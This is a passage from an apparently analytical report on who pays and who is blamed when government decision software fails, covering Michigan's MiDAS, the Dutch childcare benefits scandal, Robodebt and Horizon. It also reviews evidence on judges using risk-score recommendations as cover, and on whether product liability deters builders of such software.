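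The first time, in 2019, the state argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late. The court held that the time limit began when the agency took their money, rather than when it sent the notices, so they had sued in time. In Cahoo's case in 2023, the federal court also held that the loss occurred when the agency took the money, but there the holding helped the officials, because it meant that the notices and the chance to appeal had come before the loss.

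In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). The Court of Claims gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, about ten days after news that the vendors had settled (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

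Bridge Michigan put the number of people covered at about 3,200. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said they would all recover more than they had lost, with additional money for those who had suffered a traumatic event such as losing a home. That is a good outcome by the standards of such cases, but it reached less than a tenth of the people MiDAS accused. The others received only refunds from the agency's review, so those who had never paid the penalty received nothing, however much the accusation had harmed them.

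Another lawsuit produced no money because the plaintiffs, a trade union, a legal aid group and several people accused of fraud, had asked a federal court only to change how the agency worked. Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reported that the agency agreed to keep the reforms it had made after it stopped automatic findings, and to make sure that people could respond to accusations. Gilman notes that lawyers returned to court years later, alleging that the agency had broken this agreement. She also describes a separate $55 million settlement, still awaiting final approval in April 2025, for people from whom the agency collected money before it had resolved their appeals. The need for a second settlement over similar conduct suggests that paying for mistakes had not made the agency careful.

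### The Netherlands: a government resigns

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, began using software in 2013 to flag possibly fraudulent claims. The model treated low income and foreign nationality as signs of risk. Employees examined the flagged claims without any explanation for the high scores. According to Gilman, as many as 30,000 parents had to repay benefits and pay fines, often amounting to thousands of euros. Authorities placed more than 1,600 children from these families in foster care.

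Software was only part of the problem. Dutch officials and courts read the law to mean that a parent who had made a small error, such as failing to prove that she had paid her own share of the fees, had to return the whole year's benefit. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the tax authority for assuming from the outset that 80% of the recipients it investigated were cheating. Officials working by hand could have ruined families under the same rules, but they would have taken longer to find as many.

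The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, led his party to victory in an election two months later and formed the next government. Prosecutors also announced that January that they would not open a criminal investigation. The finance ministry had itself reported the tax authority for suspected extortion by officials and discrimination. The prosecutors said that the authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution for its public duties, and that they had seen no evidence that individual officials had committed those crimes.

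The Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using people's nationality and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. In both cases, one part of the state paid another.

The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and the total cost has reached billions of euros. The tax authority had developed the risk model itself, so the parents had no vendor to sue.

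### Australia: officials who knew

Australia's Robodebt scheme made almost the same arithmetical mistake as MiDAS. From 2015 the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits during term would appear to have earned money throughout the year. The agency then asked her to prove that she hadn't, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and if she couldn't, it sent her a debt notice.

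The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for debts calculated this way. The Federal Court later said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It agreed to refund that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay another A$112 million in compensation.

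A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income did not comply with social security law. In a sealed chapter, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, named people she was referring for possible civil or criminal action. She also thought the evidence appeared to show elements of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong for which officials are liable if they knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers and harm someone.

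The consequences for individuals have been slow and mild. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of department, had between them breached the code of conduct 97 times. It could fine, demote or reprimand those still working for the government, but could do nothing to those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. A watchdog then criticised the commission's head, who knew one of the six, for not distancing himself enough from that decision. In February 2025 the commission said it would investigate after all.

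The victims were able to reopen the settlement because of evidence that officials had known about the legal problem. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The welfare department had built the scheme largely by itself, so again there was no outside builder to share the cost.

### Britain: a builder with a "moral obligation"

Horizon is the least like the others, because it never decided whether anyone was guilty. It was the accounting system that the Post Office, a company owned by the British state, installed in its branches from 1999. Fujitsu and a British firm it had taken over built and ran the system. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. If the Post Office suspected theft or false accounting, it could prosecute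 the sub-postmaster itself, because English law lets private bodies bring criminal cases.

Bugs in Horizon created some of these shortfalls. Courts in England presume that a computer is working properly unless there is evidence that it isn't, and sub-postmasters had no access to the records that might have provided such evidence. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them after prosecutions by the Post Office. More than 200 went to prison.

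In 2019 a group of 555 sub-postmasters settled with the Post Office for £57.75 million. After legal and funding costs, only about £12 million was left, or a little over £20,000 each. Days later the judge ruled that the Horizon accounting software had contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act quashing hundreds of convictions. By the middle of 2025 compensation schemes had paid out more than £1 billion, most of it from taxpayers.

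Fujitsu paid none of the compensation. Its European head, Paul Patterson, told members of Parliament in January 2024 that the company had a "moral obligation" to contribute, but by the end of 2025 it had not named a sum. The sub-postmasters had contracts only with the Post Office, and the 555 who sued together had not sued Fujitsu. In 2025 Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office had bankrupted over a shortfall of about £25,000, sued both the Post Office and Fujitsu.

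People on the builder's side face a more serious threat of criminal liability here than in the other three cases, because of their testimony rather than the bugs. Fujitsu employees had testified that Horizon was reliable, and the judge in the group case was concerned enough about their evidence to refer it to prosecutors. The police opened an investigation in 2020. By June 2025 they had identified seven suspects across the wider scandal but had charged nobody, and they planned to wait for a public inquiry to finish.

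### Four failures compared

| | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Robodebt, Australia | Horizon, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | FAST and CSG, with the agency | The tax authority | Mostly the welfare department | Fujitsu |
| What the system did | Found fraud automatically | Chose claims for officials to examine | Calculated debts unless people disproved them | Supplied evidence of shortfalls |
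| Officials or managers | Sued; the last two won immunity in 2023 | Government resigned; prosecutors declined to investigate | 12 breached the code of conduct; corruption investigation opened in 2025 | Among those under police investigation in 2025; nobody charged |
| Builder's legal exposure | Two companies settled in 2024 | None separate from the state's | None separate from the state's | One sub-postmaster's suit in 2025; ex-employees' evidence under police investigation |
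| Who compensated victims | State, $20 million; vendors, $180,000 | State, billions of euros | State, A$112 million, with A$475 million more agreed in 2025 | Post Office and taxpayers, over £1 billion by mid-2025 |

Nearly all of the compensation in every case came from public money. In Michigan, the vendors paid less than 1% of the two settlements. No official or manager is known to have paid damages to a victim, although Australian public servants could be fined by their employer.

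Immunity can't fully explain why officials didn't pay victims, because officials in Australia and Britain didn't pay either, and those countries have nothing like American qualified immunity. Proving that an official knowingly abused her power is hard anywhere, and a victim with a good claim would rather sue a government that can pay. Abolishing qualified immunity in Michigan might therefore have let Cahoo take Moffett-Massey to trial without changing who paid. The builders FAST and CSG paid very little, even though they had no immunity and lost most of their important motions. Fujitsu, another builder, had still paid nothing more than 25 years after its system went into branches.

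Writing software in-house did not make governments more careful, at least here. Michigan hired companies that victims could sue and Australia mostly wrote its own software, but both spread people's earnings over weeks in which they hadn't worked. This compares only two systems, though, and in Michigan the agency seems to have set the rules that did the most damage.

These four cases are also famous because they went badly wrong and the victims eventually got a hearing. Cases where people never discovered the error are missing, and so are systems that worked. The four cases therefore can't show how often builders avoid paying, or whether caseworkers would have done better. They also can't show whether liability deters builders, because a company that refused to bid for MiDAS for fear of lawsuits would not appear in the court records.

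Delays in compensation affect officials' incentives, because an official choosing a system today can reasonably expect someone else to be in her job by the time the government has to pay. Michigan switched on MiDAS in 2013 and paid in 2024, under a different governor. Australia was still agreeing to new compensation ten years after Robodebt began, and Britain took two decades to reach its first large settlement.

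## Do officials lean on automation to escape blame?

Officials almost never pay damages, so any who use software to protect themselves are probably trying to avoid criticism. The most careful evidence that they do this comes from Kentucky, where judges became much more willing to release defendants once the state started recommending release.

### Cheaper mistakes in Kentucky

Within 24 hours of someone's arrival in a Kentucky jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decides on bail in a few minutes. She can set money bail, which keeps a defendant who can't pay in jail, or release him without payment. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail in 2018 because he couldn't pay $7,500.

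From March 2011, the officers used a twelve-question checklist to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime. A pending case added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to the maximum of 24 high. Officers could tell the judge the risk level but not the score.

On 8 June 2011 a new state law began recommending release without money bail for every defendant who scored as low or moderate risk. It didn't change how officers calculated the score, and it recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The legislature wanted judges to be much more lenient. About 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail.

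Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to test two theories of why officials follow software. The first is that a recommendation helps the judge predict what the defendant will do. If that were the only reason, the new law should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level. The second is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she did what the state advised.

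Albright's model of the second theory assumes that a judge cares only about her reputation. When she releases a man who then commits a crime, everyone can see her mistake. When she jails him, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved. She therefore sets money bail if

*P*(misconduct) × *C*(misconduct) > *P*(detention) × *C*(detention),

where *P*(misconduct) is the chance that he offends or misses court if she releases him, *P*(detention) is the chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, and each *C* is what that outcome costs her.

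Suppose a visible mistake harms the judge's reputation by 50 units, jailing someone harms it by 10, and the defendant has a 40% chance of being unable to pay. Setting money bail then does an expected 4 units of harm, so she sets it for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 8%. If the recommendation halves the blame for a mistake, to 25, her threshold rises to 16%. She now releases people whose risk is between 8% and 16%, although she considers them as dangerous as before.

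Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The first test compared changes in the rate of lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The rate rose by 15 percentage points in the first group, about half the starting rate of 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

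The second test looked at the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is almost the same as one with 14, but only the first comes with a recommendation. After the law, lenient decisions were 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" about one defendant and "high" about the other, and because defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony record. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 percentage points, about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient decisions for defendants who scored 14.

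Both estimates are too high if some judges didn't use the risk levels until the law required them to discuss them. Albright estimated how often this happened from a different cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives the range in the third row of the table.

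| Group | Starting or comparison rate of lenient decisions | Change in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-risk and moderate-risk defendants | 31% | 15 | About 50% |
| Near the moderate–high cut-off, first estimate | 16% | 6.2 | About 40% |
| Near the moderate–high cut-off, corrected | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30–40% |
| Minor charge and no risk factors | 66% | About 15 | 22% |

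The last row is the best evidence against the prediction theory. These defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no earlier convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, so a "low risk" label gave judges no new information. Judges still became more lenient towards them when given the recommendation.

Fear of damages can't explain this, because Kentucky's judges already had absolute immunity for their bail decisions. Albright writes that recommendations reduce judges' "liability", but the harm in the model is to their reputations. If judges wanted protection from blame, it must have been mainly blame from voters, newspapers and colleagues. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The builder has no part in this explanation. The state's pretrial agency wrote the checklist, and the legislature set the cut-off for recommending leniency.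 Had the cut-off been 2 instead of 14, far fewer people would have been recommended for release on the same scores.

The study is more convincing about the effect of recommendations than about the reason for it. A judge might follow one because she thinks the legislature is entitled to set bail policy, or because agreeing saves her from having to give a reason, and either motive would produce the same results. The study's pre-law period was also less than three months long, so its estimates at the cut-off are imprecise. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) cites earlier research by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply once administrators' support faded. Judges could still cite the law at that point, so the fall looks more like a decline in compliance than the loss of an excuse.

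### When judges want cover, and when they don't

Elections are another test, because criticism is more damaging to officials who face a vote. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

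This fits the cover hypothesis, since releasing someone against a recommendation makes it easier for an opponent to attack the judge. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Albright notes that this was partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. But judges might become tougher before elections even without software. Esthappan describes other work by the same three economists, which found that judges were more punitive than risk scores indicated after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, so a lenient recommendation may not give a frightened judge enough cover.

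Immigration officers seem to respond to recommendations too. According to Albright, David Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2024) found that release rates at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains immigrants, fell by half after its software stopped recommending release. ICE changed the software's predictions at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the missing recommendation. The agency's leaders may also have wanted fewer releases, and its officers, unlike judges, have to do what those leaders want.

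Officials can lean on a recommendation even when it doesn't come from software. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines in which court staff had made arithmetical errors on the worksheets. The mistaken recommendations raised some sentences and lowered others, so judges were apparently following the worksheets long before they were offered algorithms.

Interviews give a better view of motive. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Judges often opened by saying, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When a score was inconvenient, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave their own view of the case. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted that the score was sometimes "a justification to do something that a victim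 doesn't want us to do". Another ordered a man detained despite his low score because he had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine.

The judges themselves describe using the score as cover against blame, but they cite it only when it helps them, so the software has less influence than their opening statement suggests. Esthappan also found that they feared only one kind of mistake, which was releasing a man who then hurts someone, because the judge may end up on the news. Jailing a harmless man against the software's advice does a judge no political harm. The score is therefore most useful as cover to a judge who wants to be lenient, as in Kentucky.

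Some of the same judges also used the scores because they lacked time. One said he relied on the number when he had rushed into court without reading the file. This is the workload motive in the cancellation hypothesis, and in a five-minute hearing even the judge may find it hard to separate that motive from the wish for an excuse.

Pennsylvania's judges, by contrast, ignored their software. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about a sentencing tool the state had introduced. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing", and some didn't know they were supposed to use it. One asked how its recommendations would arrive.

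Pennsylvania judges' indifference to the sentencing tool is only weak evidence against the cover hypothesis. An elected judge might want an excuse for a sentence, but the tool offered hardly any. Campaigners had persuaded the state's sentencing commission not to show judges the risk scores, so the tool only advised them to order "additional information" about low-risk and high-risk defendants, usually a report that could take 60 days. A judge can't defend an unpopular sentence by saying that a computer advised her to order a report. Pruss attributes the judges' indifference mainly to how the courts were organised, including poor training and uninformative reports, and not to distrust of algorithms. The case does show that officials won't use a system merely because the law tells them to, so we can't assume that software decides whatever it advises on.

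### Does the public accept the excuse?

Officials have reason to use automation as cover only if it reduces the blame they receive, or if they believe it does. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether it reduces blame. Nearly 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Respondents then rated how much they blamed each person or system involved.

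Respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation more than one who had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. They also placed more blame on a judge who had rejected its advice to imprison the defendant, by about 6% of the scale. The difference between these two increases was too small to be meaningful. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from software. Respondents blamed the algorithm as well, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge.

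In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the extra blame was smaller and could have been due to chance. The safest reading is that following an algorithm made little difference either way. One possible reason is that many respondents in the second experiment thought a judge who agreed with the software had failed to use her own judgement, and they blamed her more. People who trusted experts were harder on judges who rejected the advice, but most of the sample didn't trust experts that much.

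These results fit poorly with the cover hypothesis, but they don't refute Albright's explanation. A judge acts on the blame she expects, and she may be wrong about how the public would react. The Kentucky judges also had a better excuse than the fictional judge in the experiment, because they could cite a state law and he could cite only a program "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts". Voters may be more willing to forgive a judge for following the legislature than for following a computer.

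Other experiments' results conflict with this one's and with each other. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness*, found that 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for public-sector errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. *The algorithm let them do it* reports that, in scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, people held a biased decision-maker less responsible when AI had given advice, and that advice from a human had about the same effect. An AI adviser may therefore reduce the blame an official receives, but perhaps no more than a human adviser would.

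Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Ozer and colleagues let respondents blame the judge and the algorithm on separate scales, so total blame could grow. In the experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault between the parties. When the total is fixed, any share given to the software reduces someone else's, and a person is likely to be blamed less. Because a program can't pay damages, the jurors then had to reassign the AI system's share to the remaining parties. An official whose share falls in a survey that measures only the first division might see it rise again in court.

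The most direct evidence on the accountability gap comes from a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found that respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But respondents held an agency more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside organisation had.

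If that holds elsewhere, automating a decision does not shield an agency from blame, but buying the software from a company does. The law creates the opposite incentive, because it favours state agencies that write their own software. An agency head who worries more about bad publicity than lawsuits would therefore buy the software. The Dutch respondents may not be typical, though, because the risk model in their country's childcare benefits scandal was the tax authority's own. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, suspected that the scandal had made the Dutch civil servants in their earlier experiment more alert to algorithmic bias.

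### Signing for the machine

An official who signs off a system's decisions may take the blame for other people. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world that call for a human to check or make the final decision. He objects first that people do this badly, because they defer to software even after training and often make the outcome worse when they override it. His second objection is that the requirement moves responsibility down the hierarchy. Agency leaders choose the system and vendors design it, but the person who signs appears to have made the mistake.

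Green thinks this lets leaders and vendors promote an algorithm's strengths, then play down its role when people criticize it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support to offer job seekers. When critics pointed out its limitations, the agency described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green's main example is a Detroit case that predates Porcha Woodruff's, in which police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face recognition match. All three companies that had produced the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief told a television interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet by Green's account the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate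 officers have to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid investigating the wrong person, and a chief who gives them such a tool should expect some officers to fail. The detective may well have investigated carelessly, as the chief said, but disciplining him did not address the decision to buy the software.

In a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The researcher Madeleine Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash, is an obvious example.

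Recent experiments support the idea that people look for a human to hold responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 participants, who read about a two-member bank team that had wrongly handled loans. Participants put more responsibility on the human member when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did so even when asked to imagine being that human, and they seemed to reason that the AI had less freedom to act differently. The researchers didn't register their predictions in advance, and they studied a bank scenario rather than a welfare office, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

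Staff outside government report something similar. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) draws on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where employees had to defend AI decisions they hadn't made and often didn't understand. They rarely passed on the system's output unchanged. A caseworker who has to explain a stopped benefit to an angry claimant is in much the same position.

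Signing off on a decision made with software can therefore protect some officials from blame while exposing others to it. The judges Esthappan studied choose when to mention a score, speak for themselves in open court and have no manager who can discipline them for a bad ruling. The Detroit detective worked for the man who had decided to use the software, and that man, rather than the detective, spoke on television. Officials seem to be protected when they have the independence or rank to give their own account of what went wrong.

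How an organisation describes its software may also affect how carefully people check the software's work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave private-sector managers in finance and human resources five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an "AI employee" had, and some that a human employee had. Across the whole sample, the label made no clear difference.

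The label mattered only to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their staff charts. When the AI was called an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool", these managers caught 16% fewer errors and requested further review 44% more often. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 more to the AI. Rogelberg (2026) reported the study in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, under a headline that also called human workers "sloppier and lazier". That is too strong for an effect found only in a subgroup. Of the 1,261 managers in the initial survey, 23% had AI agents on their charts, or about 290 people split between three labels. If the finding holds up, an agency that gives its benefits software a name and a job title could make its staff less likely to catch the software's errors.

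### Following a system and choosing one

Nearly all of this evidence is about people who already have a system to use, but the cover hypothesis is also about the earlier decision to automate. Kentucky's judges didn't choose the checklist or the recommendation. The legislature imposed the recommendation for reasons of cost and policy, because the number of people behind bars had grown sharply over the previous decade. A judge who welcomes an excuse once she has one might never have asked for it, and might have voted against the law.

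Pennsylvania's sentencing tool suggests more about why officials adopt automation, even though judges there ignored it. The legislature ordered a risk assessment in 2010, and the sentencing commission spent most of a decade developing one. Pruss argues that the result satisfied the legal mandate and created a false impression that the state had done something evidence-based about mass incarceration. On that view, the tool's existence shielded the people who ordered it from blame, whether or not anyone used it. But this is her interpretation, and legislators may sincerely have expected the tool to work.

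Buying a controversial system can also attract blame, so an official who wants to avoid blame might reasonably decide not to buy one. Ozer and colleagues note that as public scrutiny increased, several places dropped contracts for COMPAS, the sentencing score in the Loomis case, and for PredPol, which predicts where crime will happen. Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger, whom Esthappan cites, found that local political controversy affects whether state policymakers require risk assessments in court or abandon them.

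A more direct test is under way. In *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026) are asking municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland what kinds of system they would want and when they would use them. One experiment examines whether officials will give up fairness and accountability for protection from personal blame. Another examines whether they prefer to hand a decision to AI when the decision could provoke a public backlash, which is close to what the cover hypothesis predicts. The researchers were still collecting data in April 2026. The choices are hypothetical and have no consequences for the participants, so purchasing records would be better evidence, especially if they showed agencies buying decision software soon after a scandal over decisions staff had made by hand.

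## Does liability make builders hold back?

No study appears to have measured whether fear of lawsuits keeps companies from selling decision systems to governments. The closest research is about manufacturers, mostly of medical devices. Some evidence also comes from laws that reduced sellers' legal risk to encourage them to sell, and from how government suppliers have behaved.

A builder worried about liability could refuse the contract, charge more, insist on a cap on its liability, or sell the same software as a tool whose recommendations an official has to approve. Only a refusal keeps such software out of government, and only if no competitor takes the contract.

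### Five cents' worth of plastic

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. DuPont supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each joint and earned a few thousand dollars in total. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. Galasso and Luo (2019) report 651 lawsuits in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*. DuPont won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

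DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded indemnities and proof that the customer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. A general loss of confidence in implants therefore probably doesn't explain the decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the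 implant. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat this part of their analysis as only illustrative.

Their model shows when liability raises a price and when it makes a supplier stop selling. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and the amounts customers would pay for it are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The supplier earns most by charging $50, and half the customers buy. If each sale also brings an expected legal cost of $40, the best price rises by half that amount, to $70, and 30% of customers buy. Once the legal cost exceeds $100, no customer would pay enough to cover it, and the supplier leaves the market. DuPont could leave easily because implants were a tiny part of its business. Its own patenting didn't decline.

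### How liability can make products safer

Being sued directly seems to have a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During it, the sued companies were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of the same type. Competitors selling that type also applied less often, but their decline was smaller. The sued companies applied for approval of other types as often as before, and their applications for the disputed type recovered soon after the litigation ended. The devices they introduced during and after the litigation were also safer.

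Companies may delay new products during a lawsuit partly because the other side can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. A vendor of benefits software could put off correcting a faulty rule for the same reason, and the rule would go on harming people until the case ended.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that low to moderate liability costs went with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. The comparison can't fully rule out the reverse explanation, that companies with more new products need more insurance.

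Customers' liability matters too. Galasso and Luo found in earlier work that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, companies patented fewer medical devices. The likely reason is that doctors who can be sued will pay for devices that prevent injuries. Officials with immunity are like the doctors who were protected from suits. If the same holds for software, official immunity makes agencies less willing to pay for safer systems, even if it doesn't affect how many systems they buy.

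### Which builders resemble DuPont?

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model is much more like DuPont than a specialist government vendor is. Suppose it charges two cents to read a benefit claim, and a state's system reads a million claims. The company earns $20,000, which might not cover a month of legal fees if someone sued. It has plenty of other customers, so it could forbid this use and lose little revenue. FAST Enterprises, by contrast, specialises in selling to governments, so it could avoid the risk only by giving up most of its business.

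The comparison has other weaknesses. Patients with broken implants had physical injuries, which are easier to sue over than lost benefits. Implant makers had few alternative suppliers, whereas an agency can choose among several AI models or write if-then rules itself. And patents measure invention rather than sales, which are the subject of the deterrence hypothesis.

The biggest difference is the amount of litigation. DuPont faced hundreds of lawsuits, while suits against builders of government decision systems have been rare and, in Michigan, cheap to settle. Nobody has tested whether Viscusi and Moore's pattern applies to software. If it does, these builders are at the low end of the range, where more liability would be expected to make them improve their products rather than withdraw.

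### Protection for anti-terrorism products

Congress has tried to attract suppliers by reducing their liability. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it worried that companies would not sell security technology for civilian use. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) protect sellers of approved anti-terrorism products, services and software from claims arising from a terrorist attack. The criteria in the U.S. Code include how well the technology works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that nobody would deploy it without protection.

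A DHS official described three levels of approval in a 2025 presentation, Security Industry Association's *Luncheon With Special Guests From DHS* (2025).

| Level | What the seller must show | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental designation | The technology has potential | The same as full designation, for about three years and with limits on use |
| Designation | It has proved effective | A cap on liability, no punitive damages, and lawsuits only in federal court |
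| Certification | It will very likely stay effective | All of the above, plus a presumed contractor defence |

DHS reviewers assess the technology and set the amount of insurance the seller must carry, which becomes the cap on its liability. They aim to finish in 120 days. The presumed defence is much more generous than the ordinary contractor defence. The government doesn't have to write or approve specifications before the sale, and the customer can be a private company. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in what it told DHS.

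DHS had approved more than 1,400 applications for liability protection by May 2025. It approved 75 technologies in 2025, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*, a reposted DHS review. These approvals show that companies want the protection, but not that they would have stayed out of the market without it.

A White House assessment, *Detailed Information on the Science and Technology* (2008), rated the programme "Effective", but it mostly measured how applications were handled. Between 2006 and 2007, applications rose from 104 to 170, awards rose from 66 to 84, and the average processing time fell from 163 days to 113. None of these figures measures whether the Act brought a product to market. To find out, researchers could compare products that only just won approval with similar ones that DHS turned down.

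Recent approvals suggest that liability was not always the obstacle. DHS's *Designations* lists ten approvals from June to September 2026, including security programmes for four stadiums and arenas and a company's high-security fencing. The Chicago White Sox would very likely have guarded their stadium without liability protection. The protection may still have improved the security they bought, as DHS says it did for arenas generally.

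The Act also covers products closer to decision systems. ZeroEyes, whose AI looks for guns in security video, has full designation under the Act. According to Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act designation*, this removes its customers' liability for claims from terrorist attacks. But if the software mistakes an umbrella for a rifle when there is no terrorist attack, and armed police injure the man holding it, the Act protects nobody from liability. Nor would it protect anyone if a system wrongly accused people of benefits fraud. We can therefore learn little from the Act about how builders would respond to protection from lawsuits over everyday mistakes.

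### What Utah waived

An AI sandbox lets a company test a product under state supervision while the state temporarily waives particular rules. Utah created one in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to do this, but Utah waived the requirements, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene.

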